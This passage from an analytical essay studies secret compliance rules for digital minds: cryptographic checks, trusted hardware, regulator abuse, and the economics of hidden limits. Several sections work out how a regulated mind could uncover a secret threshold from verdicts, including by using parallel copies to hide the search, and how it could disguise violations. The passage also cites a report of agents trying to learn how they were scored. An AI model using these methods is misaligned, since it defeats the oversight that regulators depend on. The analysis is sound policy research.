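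The mind first chooses two random strings, called labels, for every wire in U. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, the mind encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels, then shuffles the four encrypted entries. For an AND gate, for example, three entries contain the output label for 0 and one contains the output label for 1. Someone who holds one label for each input wire can decrypt exactly one entry per gate and work through U to the final output without learning which bits the labels stand for.

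The mind sends the regulator the scrambled gates and the labels that represent τ. The regulator also needs the labels that represent P, but asking for them would reveal P to the mind. If the mind instead sent both labels for each bit, the regulator could try out other rules. *Oblivious transfer* avoids both problems by giving the regulator only the label it needs for each bit of P. The regulator learns nothing about the other label, and the mind doesn't learn which one the regulator received. The regulator then evaluates the circuit and looks up whether the final label means "permitted" or "forbidden".

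The regulator learns the verdict, and the mind learns only the maximum size of the rule. Neither has to trust a third party, but in this basic version each has to trust the other to follow the protocol. A dishonest mind could garble a different circuit that always outputs "permitted", or it could enter an old trace. To prevent this, the mind has to add a zero-knowledge proof that it garbled U correctly and that its labels represent the trace inside the commitment c.

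This takes a lot of computation. For a rule with n gates, constructions based on Leslie Valiant's 1976 work need a universal circuit of roughly three to five times n log₂ n gates. A rule with a million gates becomes a circuit with 60 to 100 million, and the mind has to garble it, send it and prove that it did so correctly. A rule that reads a whole day's trace would have far more than a million gates even before this conversion.

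However, a universal circuit hides everything about the rule except its size, and the regulator may not need that much secrecy. With the threshold rule, the regulator may only want to hide T. A public program can then count the operations N(τ), and the mind can prove in the ordinary way that it has committed to the right count. The secret part is then only a comparison of two numbers, which takes a few hundred gates.

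### Thresholds: privacy-preserving blueprints

Kohlweiss, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen introduced *privacy-preserving blueprints* in 2023 to handle problems of this kind in private cryptocurrencies. An auditor publishes a function f and commits to a secret input x. Each user attaches to every transaction an *escrow*, an encrypted message that the auditor can decrypt to f(x, v), where v is the user's own data. If x is a threshold, f returns a message m when v > x and nothing otherwise. This message might be the user's identity or a key that unlocks further records. If x is a watchlist of suspicious accounts, f reveals the accounts in a transaction only when one of them is on the list. Anyone can check that an escrow is well formed, so the network can reject transactions that lack a valid one.

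In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Blueprints for Threshold Comparison*, Tiwari, Eldridge and Green compare several ways to build such a blueprint. In the first, the auditor encrypts the rule x with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets other people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, and publishes the result. The user then computes an encryption of f(x, v) and proves that they did so correctly. The resulting escrow is short, but the proof has to cover every step of the encrypted computation, which Tiwari and colleagues consider infeasible at present.

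The second is to use garbled circuits. The auditor's oblivious transfer requests, one for each bit of x, serve as a public key that all users share, so each user needs to send only one message. Kohlweiss and colleagues described this option but did not implement it. Tiwari and colleagues knew of no implementation, so they wrote one.

They also designed a more efficient method that works only for thresholds. For example, suppose counts run from 0 to 99 and the threshold T is 57. The regulator publishes a hundred public keys, numbered 0 to 99. Keys 0 to 57 are dummies, so nobody can decrypt a message encrypted with them, and keys 58 to 99 are real. Subjects can't tell which are which. A subject with count v encrypts m with key number v and proves that it used the right key for its committed count. The regulator can read m only if v is above 57.

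Large counts would need far too many keys, so the method works digit by digit. The regulator publishes one row of keys for the tens digit, in which 0 to 5 are dummies, and another row for the units digit, in which 0 to 7 are dummies. The subject then encrypts three things:

- m, with the tens key that matches its own tens digit;
- a random pad, with the next tens key up;
- m again, with the units key that matches its own units digit, and then masked with the pad.

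If the count is 63, tens key 6 is real and the regulator reads m directly. If it is 59, tens key 5 is a dummy, but key 6 is real and gives the regulator the pad. The regulator uses the pad to remove the mask, and units key 9 then reveals m. If the count is 52, the regulator again gets the pad, but units key 2 is a dummy, so m stays hidden. If it is 48, units key 8 is real, but tens keys 4 and 5 are both dummies, so the regulator never gets the pad and the last item stays masked. The regulator can't distinguish a correct pad from random numbers, so it learns nothing from a failed attempt, not even how close the count came.

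Tiwari and colleagues measured the last two methods on a desktop computer. The size of the homomorphic escrow is a best-case estimate.

| Method | Escrow for 32-bit numbers | Time to make it | Escrow for 64-bit numbers | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 2,252 bytes | No feasible proof | – | – |
| Garbled circuit | 13,472 bytes | 12 seconds | 26,784 bytes | 30 seconds |
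| Digit by digit | 1,600 bytes | 4.4 seconds | 3,136 bytes | 7.9 seconds |

Hiding T adds only a few seconds a day to the much longer computation needed to prove the count itself. A 64-bit number is too small for a limit of 10^27 operations, but the regulator could count in billions of operations. The threshold also has to apply to a running total. A scheme by David and colleagues adds up amounts across transactions, but its escrows grow with the largest amount it permits, reaching 385 kilobytes for a limit of 1,000 units. A mind doesn't need this scheme if its daily commitments already carry the total forward.

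If the mind is under the threshold, the regulator learns nothing about its count. If it is over, the regulator gets m and usually some of the leading digits of the count. The mind learns neither T nor the verdict. The regulator never receives readable data about compliant subjects, so the mind doesn't have to trust it to discard any. But the mind gets no certificate to show its landlord, because an escrow looks equally valid either way. To provide one, the regulator would have to announce each verdict and prove that it had decrypted the escrow correctly.

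### Lists: private set intersection

For the list rule, the regulator has a list L of hazardous designs and the mind has the designs it produced that day. *Private set intersection* is a family of protocols that find the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. Frankle and colleagues mention proposals to use it for surveillance searches across large databases and for searches of records of who communicated with whom.

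One method encodes the list L as a polynomial. Suppose each design has a number as its fingerprint, and L contains 3 and 7. The regulator forms the polynomial p(z) = (z − 3)(z − 7) = z² − 10z + 21, which is zero only when z is on the list. It encrypts the coefficients 1, −10 and 21 and sends them to the mind. The encryption lets others add encrypted numbers together and multiply them by known ones.

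The mind takes a design with fingerprint v, picks a random number r, and computes an encryption of r · p(v) + v. If v is 7, p(v) is zero and the regulator decrypts the answer to get 7, which is on its list. If v is 5, p(v) is −4 and the regulator gets 5 − 4r, which reveals nothing about the design because r is random and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

The regulator therefore learns which designs matched and how many designs the mind submitted, and the mind learns only how long the list is. If the mind received the answers instead, it could submit guesses to find out which hazards are on the list.

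The basic protocol doesn't stop the mind from leaving out an incriminating design, so a compliance check also requires the mind to prove that its answers cover every design in the committed trace. Matching takes one encrypted multiplication for every pair of a design and a list entry, so 1,000 designs and 10,000 entries need about ten million. Practical versions reduce this number by sorting designs and entries into small buckets and comparing only those in the same bucket. The protocol finds only exact matches, so the list also has to include disguised variants, as SecureDNA's does, which makes it longer.

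### Sealed hardware

The alternative to computing on encrypted data is to compute on unencrypted data inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. It can also sign a statement about which program it is running, which is called attestation.

Liu and Green (2025) use a sealed hardware environment to enforce confidential contracts in *zk-agreements*. In their example, a landlord and a tenant agree on terms for returning a deposit, sign them and publish only a commitment. When the lease ends, an evaluator feeds evidence about what happened into the sealed environment, which runs the contract and outputs a ratio. A program on a blockchain checks a zero-knowledge proof and divides the money in that ratio. Liu and Green say the proof attests that the evaluation is correct, but the steps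 they list for it only check that the contract is one the parties registered. The correctness of the ratio seems to depend entirely on the hardware.

The landlord and the tenant both know the terms of their contract, but a regulator with a secret rule and a mind with a secret trace could use the same kind of hardware. Each would verify the chip's attestation and send the chip its secret in encrypted form. The chip would then evaluate P(τ), sign the verdict and erase everything else. It could do this at close to its normal speed, so a regulator could apply a complicated hidden rule to a full day's trace, which none of the cryptographic methods can do for a large mind.

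Both sides then have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has access to the chip. Liu and Green's threat model excludes physical tampering and assumes that the hardware already protects against leaks through side channels such as timing. Those are strong assumptions about a chip in a data centre, where the operator can open the machine at any time and may answer to the same government as the regulator. A successful attack would expose both the whole trace and the rule, and the victim might never find out.

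### A rule that reads out the subject's key

A dishonest regulator could use a secret rule to extract private information, because the mind can't see what the rule checks. Suppose the mind signs contracts and payments with a 256-bit secret key, which appears in the day's trace because the mind used it that day. The regulator sets the rule "forbidden if bit 1 of the key is 1" and learns the first bit from the verdict. The next day it checks bit 2. After 256 verdicts it has the whole key and can sign anything in the mind's name.

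The cryptography works as promised here, and each protocol is designed to reveal only the verdict, but each verdict is one bit of the secret. At one verdict a day, the regulator would need less than nine months to learn all 256 bits. It could also stop after 200 verdicts, because a well-funded agency could try every combination of the remaining 56 bits. The regulator could hide the question inside a genuine rule, such as "more than T operations, or bit i is 1". With a blueprint, the mind doesn't learn the verdicts either, so it wouldn't notice that about half of them came back as "forbidden".

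A similar problem arises in *Policy-Compliant Signatures*, by Badertscher, Matt and Waldner. In their scheme, Alice can sign a message to Bob only if her attributes and his together satisfy a policy, and she learns nothing else about his attributes. A central authority fixes the policy when it sets up the system. Badertscher and colleagues warn that if senders could choose the policy, a malicious sender could try many policies and work out the precise attributes of every receiver.

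Fixing the rule in advance isn't enough to protect the mind, because the trace changes every day and may well contain the date. Suppose the rule is "forbidden if bit d of the key is 1, where d is the number of days since this rule took effect". Each day's result reveals one bit, so a regulator who commits to this rule once and never changes it still learns a 256-bit key in 256 days.

With blueprints, the regulator can secretly set T to zero. Every mind that performed any counted operation is then over the threshold, and the regulator receives m from all of them. If m is a key to the day's records, the regulator can read them all. Subjects can't detect this, because the scheme hides T. Tiwari and colleagues make the auditor prove that its public keys match the threshold it committed to, and the user's software refuses to produce an escrow if this proof fails. However, an auditor that committed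 to a threshold of zero can still pass this check.

The mind therefore needs further proof, before it takes part, that the hidden rule belongs to an approved class K. The regulator proves that it knows a rule P and a value s such that Com(P; s) = c_P and P is in K. Kroll and colleagues describe this kind of proof about the policy itself.

For a threshold rule, K could contain every rule of the form "N(τ) > T" with T between 10^24 and 10^27. Proving that a committed number lies in a given range is routine in cryptography. For a list rule, K could contain every rule whose list has at most 10,000 entries, each signed by an outside panel.

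General rules are harder because the regulator would have to show that the verdict never depends on the key, for any trace the mind could produce. It is easier to keep the key away from the rule altogether. A public program could extract a few permitted facts from the trace, such as operation counts and finished designs, and pass only these to the hidden rule. The blueprint for thresholds already works this way, because the secret comparison receives a count instead of the trace. The permitted facts still need careful selection, since a hidden rule that is given the mind's drafts can test for its opinions as easily as for its designs.

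Even an approved rule can reveal too much if the regulator can apply many versions of it to the same trace. The regulator could find a 64-bit count exactly with 64 verdicts by choosing each new threshold to halve the remaining range. So the regime should allow only one committed rule per trace and require the regulator to announce when it changes the rule, though not what the change is.

The proof also reveals part of the rule. Anyone who knows that T is at least 10^24 also knows that a mind can safely perform 10^23 operations. A narrower class protects the mind better but keeps less of the rule secret. The class has to be public, because if the regulator hid it too, the mind would need another proof that the class was acceptable.

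## How much each verdict reveals about a secret rule

A mind that learns its verdicts can use the same method against the regulator. Each day it can choose what to do, see whether the verdict is "permitted" or "forbidden", and discard every candidate rule that would have given the other answer.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studies a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by asking whether it contains particular items. She calls these questions membership queries. In a compliance regime, the unknown set is the set of forbidden traces, and every checked trace is a membership query. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so a mind that starts with N equally plausible rules needs about log₂ N verdicts even if it chooses its queries perfectly. That many verdicts is enough to identify some rules, but others require infeasibly many.

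Software agents may well put effort into such a search. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents in a July incident seemed mainly motivated by learning how they were scored.

### Searching for a threshold

Suppose the mind knows the form of the threshold rule and knows that T lies between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, a range of four orders of magnitude. To find T to within 1%, it can space the candidates by a factor of 1.01. Since log₁₀ 1.01 is about 0.00432, the range holds 4 / 0.00432 ≈ 926 candidates, and log₂ 926 ≈ 9.9, so ten verdicts are enough.

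The mind always tries the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose T is 3 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations is permitted and one of 10^27 is forbidden, so after two verdicts the mind knows T to within a factor of ten. It then tries 3.2 × 10^26 (forbidden), 1.8 × 10^26 (permitted), and so on. After the tenth verdict, it knows that T lies between 2.996 × 10^26 and 3.023 × 10^26.

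A thousand copies of the mind can locate T in a single round. Each copy makes one run, with the sizes spaced 1% apart, and T lies between the largest permitted run and the smallest forbidden one. Thirty copies need two rounds, because each round's thirty verdicts divide the remaining range into 31 parts, and two rounds give 31² = 961 parts. No copy makes more than two runs, so no individual record looks like a search.

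These counts leave out the computation each trial requires. If the regulator judges only runs that actually happened, the mind has to perform each trial's operations. The ten-verdict search above uses about 3.3 × 10^27 operations, eleven times T. The single round with copies is the fastest search but uses by far the most computation, about 10^30 operations, a hundred times the largest run in it.

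The ten-verdict search also assumes that the count restarts from zero with each trial. If each day's trace carries forward the previous total, a single mind's total can only rise. A mind that started at 10^24 and raised its total by 1% a day would reach a T of 3 × 10^26 after 573 days.

Penalties also restrict the search. A mind that can tolerate only one forbidden verdict has to start at the lowest value and go up in 1% steps, which may take 925 trials. With two, it can take large steps until the first forbidden verdict, then return to the last permitted value and go up in 1% steps from there, which takes at most 43 trials. With three, it needs at most 18.

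All these burdens disappear if the regulator gives verdicts on proposed runs, as the policy engine in the draft standard for software agents does. An agent under a spending limit could propose ten payments and find the limit within minutes.

### Guessing at a list

A list rule might have 1,000 entries and identify each design by a 128-bit fingerprint. A random fingerprint would then be on the list with probability 1,000 / 2^128, or about 3 in 10^36. A mind that made a billion random trials every second for a century would have about 1 chance in 10^17 of hitting the list even once. It would learn almost nothing from the "permitted" verdicts, because it expected them.

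Angluin proves that, in the simplest case, a single secret string of n bits, no method is better than trying strings one at a time. She imagines an opponent who answers "no" to every query and keeps track of which strings are still possible. Each "no" eliminates only one string, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries. For n = 128 that is about 3 × 10^38, whereas a secret threshold with as many possible values takes 128 queries.

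The number of candidates therefore matters less than how evenly a query can split them. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys several measures of this property. One of them, the teaching dimension, is the number of examples that someone who knows the rule needs to identify it to someone else. A threshold takes two examples, the largest permitted value and the smallest forbidden one, so anyone who has located T can convey the whole rule with those two verdicts.

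A list is much less secure against a mind that has a specific guess, because one trial confirms or refutes it. One trial can also test many guesses, since the verdict covers everything in the trace. Suppose the mind suspects 500 designs and puts them all in one trace. If the verdict is "permitted", none of them is on the list. If exactly one is on the list, the mind can identify it with nine more verdicts by halving the batch each time, because 2^9 = 512.

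### Rules that subjects can run but not read

Cryptographers call a family of functions *evasive* if, for any input fixed in advance, a function drawn at random from the family almost certainly returns 0. A list rule with unguessable entries is evasive if 1 means "forbidden" and 0 means "permitted". The simplest evasive function is a *point function*, which returns 1 only on a single secret input. Password checks use point functions. The computer stores a hash of the password, and a thief who steals the hash can test guesses against it but can't read the password from it.

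A regulator can publish a list rule in the same way, by replacing each fingerprint with its hash. The mind hashes its own designs and looks for the results among the published values. The two sides don't need a joint computation, because the mind can now evaluate the predicate in step 2 of the ordinary check and produce a proof that any outsider can verify, although neither the mind nor the outsider can read the list.

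As with a hashed ruleset, this works only if nobody can try all the possibilities. SecureDNA's 30-base-pair windows have 4^30 = 2^60 possible sequences, only 16 times the number of keys in a 56-bit search. A list of plain hashes would therefore not stay secret for long, so the system has to keep the comparison on servers that outsiders can't copy.

For rules in general, the regulator would need an *obfuscator*, a tool that rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) define this precisely in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper. An obfuscated program should be a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever anyone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also compute by submitting inputs and reading the outputs.

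This guarantee does not protect a rule that someone can learn from queries. Barak and colleagues point out that such rules are trivial to obfuscate, because a learner's reconstruction reveals nothing that the queries didn't. Even if a regulator published T inside a perfect obfuscation, the mind would find T by running the program ten times.

Even a rule that nobody can learn from queries may be impossible to hide once people have code for it. Barak and colleagues prove this with a pair of programs, C and D, that share two long secret strings, α and β. C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. D takes another program, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send queries to C and D would have to guess the secrets, so in practice they get only zeros and can't tell C from a program that always returns zeros. But anyone with code for both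 programs, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1.

The paper then combines the two programs into one and strengthens the result. If standard cryptography is possible, then for some families of programs, anyone who has any working version can recover the full source code, even though queries reveal nothing. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", but they also show that counterexamples exist among simple programs. If factoring is hard, for example, they exist even among circuits that are only a few layers deep.

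Lists have better prospects. Barak and other colleagues turned to evasive functions in 2014, and *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) includes them, along with point functions, among the classes that cryptographers have obfuscated as black boxes. This can't be true of every evasive program, because C and D are themselves programs that queries almost never trigger. In *Post-Zeroizing Obfuscation* (2015), Badrinarayanan, Miles and colleagues built an obfuscator for evasive functions after new attacks had undermined several more general candidates. These attacks all require the attacker to create encodings of zero, and the new construction resisted every attack known at the time.

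### Who can write the test cases

Shen, Shi and Waters find a related limit in *Predicate Privacy in Encryption Systems*, which studies *predicate encryption*. In this kind of encryption, the holder of a master key issues tokens, each tied to one predicate. Someone with a token can test whether an encrypted record satisfies the token's predicate but learns nothing else about the record. Earlier work had protected the records, and Shen and colleagues ask whether the token can also hide the predicate.

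Shen and colleagues call hiding the predicate "inherently impossible" if encryption uses a public key, because a token holder can encrypt any record, apply the token and see the answer, as many times as they like. If encryption requires the secret key, a token holder can't create their own encrypted records, and Shen and colleagues construct a scheme for this case that hides both the records and the predicate. It handles predicates that test whether the inner product of two lists of numbers is zero, which can express "and", "or" and exact-threshold conditions.

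*How to Build Private Gmail and Private Google Docs* illustrates the difference with two online services. Anyone can send Alice an email, so the encryption has to be public. Only Alice writes her own documents, so she can encrypt them with a secret key, which keeps her searches private as well as her files.

A digital mind produces the traces that the predicate judges, so it is in the same position as someone who can write Alice's emails. The secret-key scheme doesn't help much, because the same key encrypts records and creates tokens. The mind needs that key to encrypt its traces and the regulator needs it to write rules, so each could do the other's job. The scheme suits a regulator that wants a contractor to search the regulator's own files without learning what the regulator is looking for.

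The impossibility means only that a token can't hide everything about its predicate from someone who can make up records. That person still learns no more than the answers reveal, which is practically nothing for a list with unguessable entries.

A mind can therefore test itself freely without exposing a secret rule if and only if two conditions hold. First, the mind must be unable to learn the rule from any feasible number of answers, even combined with what it already knows and what other minds will tell it. Second, it must get only the answers, either because the program runs where the mind can't inspect it or because the regulator has an obfuscation method that works for that kind of rule.

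A threshold rule fails the first condition, while a list of unguessable entries meets both. A list of hazards that experts could name from the published literature meets the first only against minds that haven't read that literature. Even in the best case, a mind can confirm a correct guess, and the regulator must be able to accept that.

A rule can also be hard to learn because its verdicts look random. But a rule that forbade half of all traces with no visible pattern would be useless as a law. Sensible rules usually treat similar cases alike, and this regularity makes them learnable.

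### Slowing the leak

If the rule is learnable, the regulator can still try to slow learning by limiting the number of verdicts, delaying them, adding errors, or repeatedly changing the rule. Each of these measures also burdens minds that only want to comply.

A limit on verdicts can't go below the number of compulsory checks. Daily checks produce 365 verdicts a year, and the threshold search needs only ten. Copies can evade a limit per subject unless the regulator counts all copies of a mind together, and even then unrelated minds can pool their results. Limits protect a list better than they protect a threshold, provided they also cap the number of designs in each trace. At one design a day, testing 10,000 guesses would take 27 years. But an honest mind that does design work would use up this quota on its first design each day, and it couldn't check a doubtful plan before acting on it.

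Delaying verdicts adds the same wait to each round of a search for the secret rule, however many trials the round contains. If every verdict takes 90 days, one mind needs 900 days for ten trials that each depend on the last verdict, but a thousand copies can run one trial each at the same time and have all their verdicts in 90 days. Meanwhile, an honest mind that broke the rule by accident on the first day could repeat the violation once a day, 89 times, before it learned of the first. The data centre couldn't suspend the mind's lease in the meantime without revealing the verdict. Privacy-preserving blueprints are the extreme case, because the mind never learns the verdict from the protocol. The verdicts reveal nothing to the mind until the regulator acts on one, but an honest mind also gets no warning before then.

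The regulator could also flip each verdict at random with some probability p. Each verdict then carries only 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the errors are independent, the search for T takes roughly 9.9 / (1 − H(p)) verdicts. The table compares this with the number of false "forbidden" verdicts that a fully compliant mind would receive in a year of daily checks.

| Share of verdicts flipped | Verdicts needed to find T within 1% | False "forbidden" verdicts per year |
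|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | About 14 | 18 |
| 10% | About 19 | 37 |
| 25% | About 52 | 91 |
| 40% | About 340 | 146 |

Adding noise to the verdicts slows the search for the secret rule too little to justify the false accusations it causes. At an error rate of 10%, the search takes less than twice as long, and the regulator wrongly accuses every compliant mind about three times a month. The regulator could avoid these accusations by flipping only "forbidden" verdicts to "permitted", but then it would knowingly let some violations pass. Noise also conflicts with the proofs described earlier, which guarantee that the verdict follows from the committed rule. The regulator would have to commit to its random choices in advance and include them in the proof. Otherwise it could punish anyone it disliked and blame the noise.

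Finally, the regulator could redraw T every week from the range between 10^24 and 10^28. A mind with one verdict a day would know T to within about 7% by the end of the week, when T was about to change. A thousand copies would know it after the first day and have six days to use it. However, an honest mind couldn't plan a month-long training run, because the run would fall under at least four different thresholds. It could only be safe by always staying below 10^24, even in weeks when the rule allowed a thousand times as much. And if models become dangerous at around 10^26 operations, any week with T at 10^27 would let dangerous runs through.

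Frequent changes make little sense when the secret rule is a list of hazards. The regulator can add new hazards, but it can't safely drop an old one just because somebody has discovered it is on the list.

### Whether a rule can work like a key

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The third was that the keys must be easy to communicate, remember and change. Petitcolas (2023) writes in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that these two requirements apply to any security system. Every secret is a potential source of failure, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

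The warning about failure also applies to compliance regimes. A regulator with a secret threshold T should expect it to come out, either through an official or through the verdicts, since about ten verdicts can expose it. The regime should therefore still work once subjects know T.

The advice to put all the secrecy into a small, replaceable part is harder to apply to a rule than to a cipher. A key is an arbitrary string, so the owner can replace a stolen one with any other string of the same length and lose only the secrecy of whatever the thief has already read. A threshold T is harder to replace, because the regulator presumably chose it based on what models above that size can do, and changing it changes which runs are forbidden. A hazardous design is even less suited to serve as a key, because it remains hazardous after it leaks.

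With a well-designed cipher, a key's owner can also encrypt millions of messages without revealing the key. Designers treat any leak through repeated use as a flaw to repair, as with the verification keys that some early proof systems leaked. A secret threshold leaks through the verdicts themselves, so better cryptography can't repair the leak.

Rules that check against a secret list fall in between. Unguessable entries stay secret through repeated checks as well as keys do, but the regulator can't replace them as it could a key. Publishing a rule's form and hiding only its parameters therefore resembles Kerckhoffs's principle but doesn't provide the same security.

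Some secrets in a compliance regime do behave like keys, such as the random number that decides which days' traces the regulator will examine most closely. Any value works equally well, the regulator can draw a new one every morning, and a leak compromises only one day's checks.

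## Whether publishing the boundary helps violators

When regulators keep a rule secret, it is usually because they expect people who know exactly what it forbids to find a way around it. This argument has four premises when applied to the digital mind on its rented machine.

1. Minds that want to do the forbidden thing will read the rule if the regulator publishes it, and couldn't easily learn it otherwise.
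2. Once they have read it, they can cheaply change what they do so that the predicate returns "permitted".
3. The changed behaviour does about as much harm as the behaviour the regulator wanted to stop.
4. If the regulator had kept the rule secret, they would have done less harm.

The conclusion needs all four premises. A secret threshold counts against premise 1, because about ten verdicts are enough to find T, although a list of unguessable entries can stay secret. Premise 4 gets the least attention, because it is easy to compare a published rule that violators exploit with a secret rule that works perfectly.

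Suppose the regulator publishes a limit of T = 10^26 operations, and a mind that had planned a run of 3 × 10^26 cuts it to 9.9 × 10^25. The new run is just under the limit, but the mind has obeyed the rule, and the regulator got the reduction it asked for. If runs of that size are still dangerous, the regulator set T too high.

Another party might do the full run but move most of the work into operations that the predicate doesn't count. This is a disguised violation, because the run now passes the check but is just as harmful. The equivalent under the list rule is to alter a hazardous design until it no longer matches any entry.

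A mind might also read the list, see that a compound it meant to use is hazardous, and pick a harmless one. This benefit is hard to get without publication, because nobody can deliberately avoid a hazard they don't know about.

Officials may call all of this gaming, but premise 3 is true only of disguised violations and of lawful activity where the regulator has set the limit in the wrong place.

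### A secret limit as a deterrent

Economists of law have studied what people do when they don't know exactly where a legal limit lies. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, model a subject that chooses a level of activity x and learns the limit only afterwards. The subject gains B(x) from the activity and pays a penalty if the limit turns out to be below x, which has probability F(x). If every violator pays the same penalty K, the subject's expected payoff is B(x) − K · F(x).

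Uncertainty about the boundary has two opposing effects. The subject may get away with a violation, which encourages it to go further. But acting more cautiously lowers its chance of being penalized, which encourages it to stop short of what the law allows. Calfee and Craswell find that either effect can be stronger.

For example, suppose the mind gains one unit of benefit for each unit of activity up to 75 and nothing from going further, and loses 40 units if it crosses the limit. If the regulator publishes a limit of 50, the mind stops there, because stopping leaves it with 50 units and going to 75 would leave it with 75 − 40 = 35.

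Now suppose the regulator keeps the limit secret, and the mind knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. At 40, the mind faces no penalty and gets 40. Each further unit up to 60 gains it 1 but raises the chance of the penalty by 1/20, which lowers its expected payoff by 40/20 = 2. Its expected payoff therefore falls from 40 at 40 units to 20 at 60 units. Beyond 60 the penalty is certain, and the mind's highest payoff is 35, at 75 units, so it chooses 40.

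Secrecy has reduced the activity from 50 to 40, but if the true limit is 50, the mind has given up ten units that the rule allowed. A regulator that wanted the mind to stop at 40 could have published a limit of 40, because the mind would still prefer 40 to 35.

The result also depends on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty | Activity with a published limit of 50 | Activity with a secret limit between 40 and 60 |
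|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 30 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 |

With a penalty of 10, the mind keeps 65 by going to 75 and taking the penalty, so it ignores the limit whether or not it knows where the limit is. With a penalty of 30, secrecy backfires. If the limit is published, the mind gets 50 by obeying and 45 by violating, so it obeys. If the limit is secret, the mind has to stop at 40 to be safe, which is worse than 45, so it goes to 75. In this example, a published limit works with any penalty above 25, while a secret one needs a penalty above 35, so between those values the mind obeys only if the limit is published.

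Widening the range of possible secret limits can have the same effect. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80 and the penalty is 40, each extra unit of activity within that range raises the mind's expected penalty by only 40/60, or about 0.67. The mind gains 1 from that unit, so it continues until it reaches 75, where it has a 92% chance of being penalized.

A regulator could try to correct for this by adjusting the penalty. Calfee and Craswell show that the best fixed fine equals the harm from one more unit of activity divided by the resulting increase in the probability of punishment, both measured at the socially best level of activity. With a secret rule, that probability depends on what subjects believe about the limit. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and they change with rumours and verdicts.

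Uncertainty also harms subjects that hardly change their behaviour. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that more uncertainty may only slightly raise or lower a rational subject's effort to comply, and still leave it worse off because the regulator is more likely to object. They use this to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. The mind in the example would likewise prefer a published limit of 45 to a secret limit averaging 50, because it keeps 45 under the first and only 40 under the second.

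In the model, the subject makes one choice and cares only about its average payoff. A secret limit would deter a more cautious mind more easily and lead it to give up more lawful activity, which is self-censorship if the activity is thinking. Under a threshold rule, any extra caution that secrecy produces is temporary, because a mind that gets a verdict every day would soon find the limit and move to 50, as it would if the regulator had published the limit.

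### When the test misses part of the harm

In the example above, x was the thing the regulator cared about, so the mind couldn't lower x without doing less harm. Most real tests measure only a proxy for the harm, which makes the case for secrecy stronger.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the situation as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury designs a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects cases. The Contestant sees the classifier and may alter its features before the Jury judges it, though doing so takes money or effort. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant correctly according to its original features.

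Suppose a regulator wants to license only minds whose skill at handling hazardous material is at least 60 out of 100, but can observe only a test score. Cramming raises the score without raising the skill. Each added point takes one unit of effort, and the licence is worth ten units of effort to any mind, so it is worthwhile to add up to ten points. If the published pass mark is 60, minds with a skill between 50 and 60 will cram and pass.

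The Jury expects the cramming and raises the pass mark to 70, which a mind with a skill of 60 can just reach by cramming and a mind with a skill of 59 can't. Everyone now gets the right result even though everyone knows the test. The drawback is that minds with a skill between 60 and 70 have to cram for a licence they already deserved. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding nearly optimal classifiers of this kind when the cost function for altering one's features has a suitable form.

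Hiding the pass mark of 70 would make this test worse. A qualified mind with a skill of 65 that believes the mark is 67 will cram to 67 and fail. A qualified mind with a skill of 61 that believes the mark is 72 won't try, because gaining eleven points would take more effort than the licence is worth. Unqualified minds, those below 60, wouldn't cram to 70 even if they knew the mark, because that would also take too much effort, so secrecy excludes no more of them.

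*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in general. It observes that in high-stakes settings such as credit scoring, people who can't see the classifier try to learn it and then game what they have learned. It defines the "price of opacity" as a hidden classifier's error minus a transparent one's, when both are designed to withstand gaming. It also gives a condition that guarantees this difference is positive, which makes transparency the better policy. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers people who start with some idea of which classifier is in use, and finds that releasing more information can reduce errors even though it makes manipulation easier.

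These results don't cover the case where minds have no idea what the test measures. Those minds wouldn't know what to cram, so the regulator could use the natural pass mark of 60 without causing any cramming.

Secrecy also helps when a violation leaves many signs and the regulator can check only a few of them. Suppose a forbidden design project leaves ten signs in the trace and the regulator's predicate tests for one. The project is worth 20 to the mind, disguising a sign subtracts 3 from that value, and the penalty for getting caught is 40. If the regulator publishes which sign it tests for, the mind disguises that one and comes out 17 ahead. If the mind doesn't know which sign is tested, disguising each one subtracts 3 but reduces the expected penalty by 4, so a mind that went ahead would disguise all ten. That would subtract 30 from a project worth 20, so the mind gives up the project.

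All four premises of the argument for secrecy are true in this example. However, the regulator could deter violations equally well by openly testing for all ten signs, since the mind would still have to disguise every one. Secrecy only lets the regulator skip nine tests. A human inspector may need to skip them, but a cryptographic check can include all ten in one predicate with a longer proof.

The regulator could also publish all ten signs as forbidden and keep only the inspection secret, by not revealing which sign it will test for each day. If the tested sign never changed, a mind could find it within four verdicts by repeatedly halving the list of candidates.

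### Field evidence on hidden inspections

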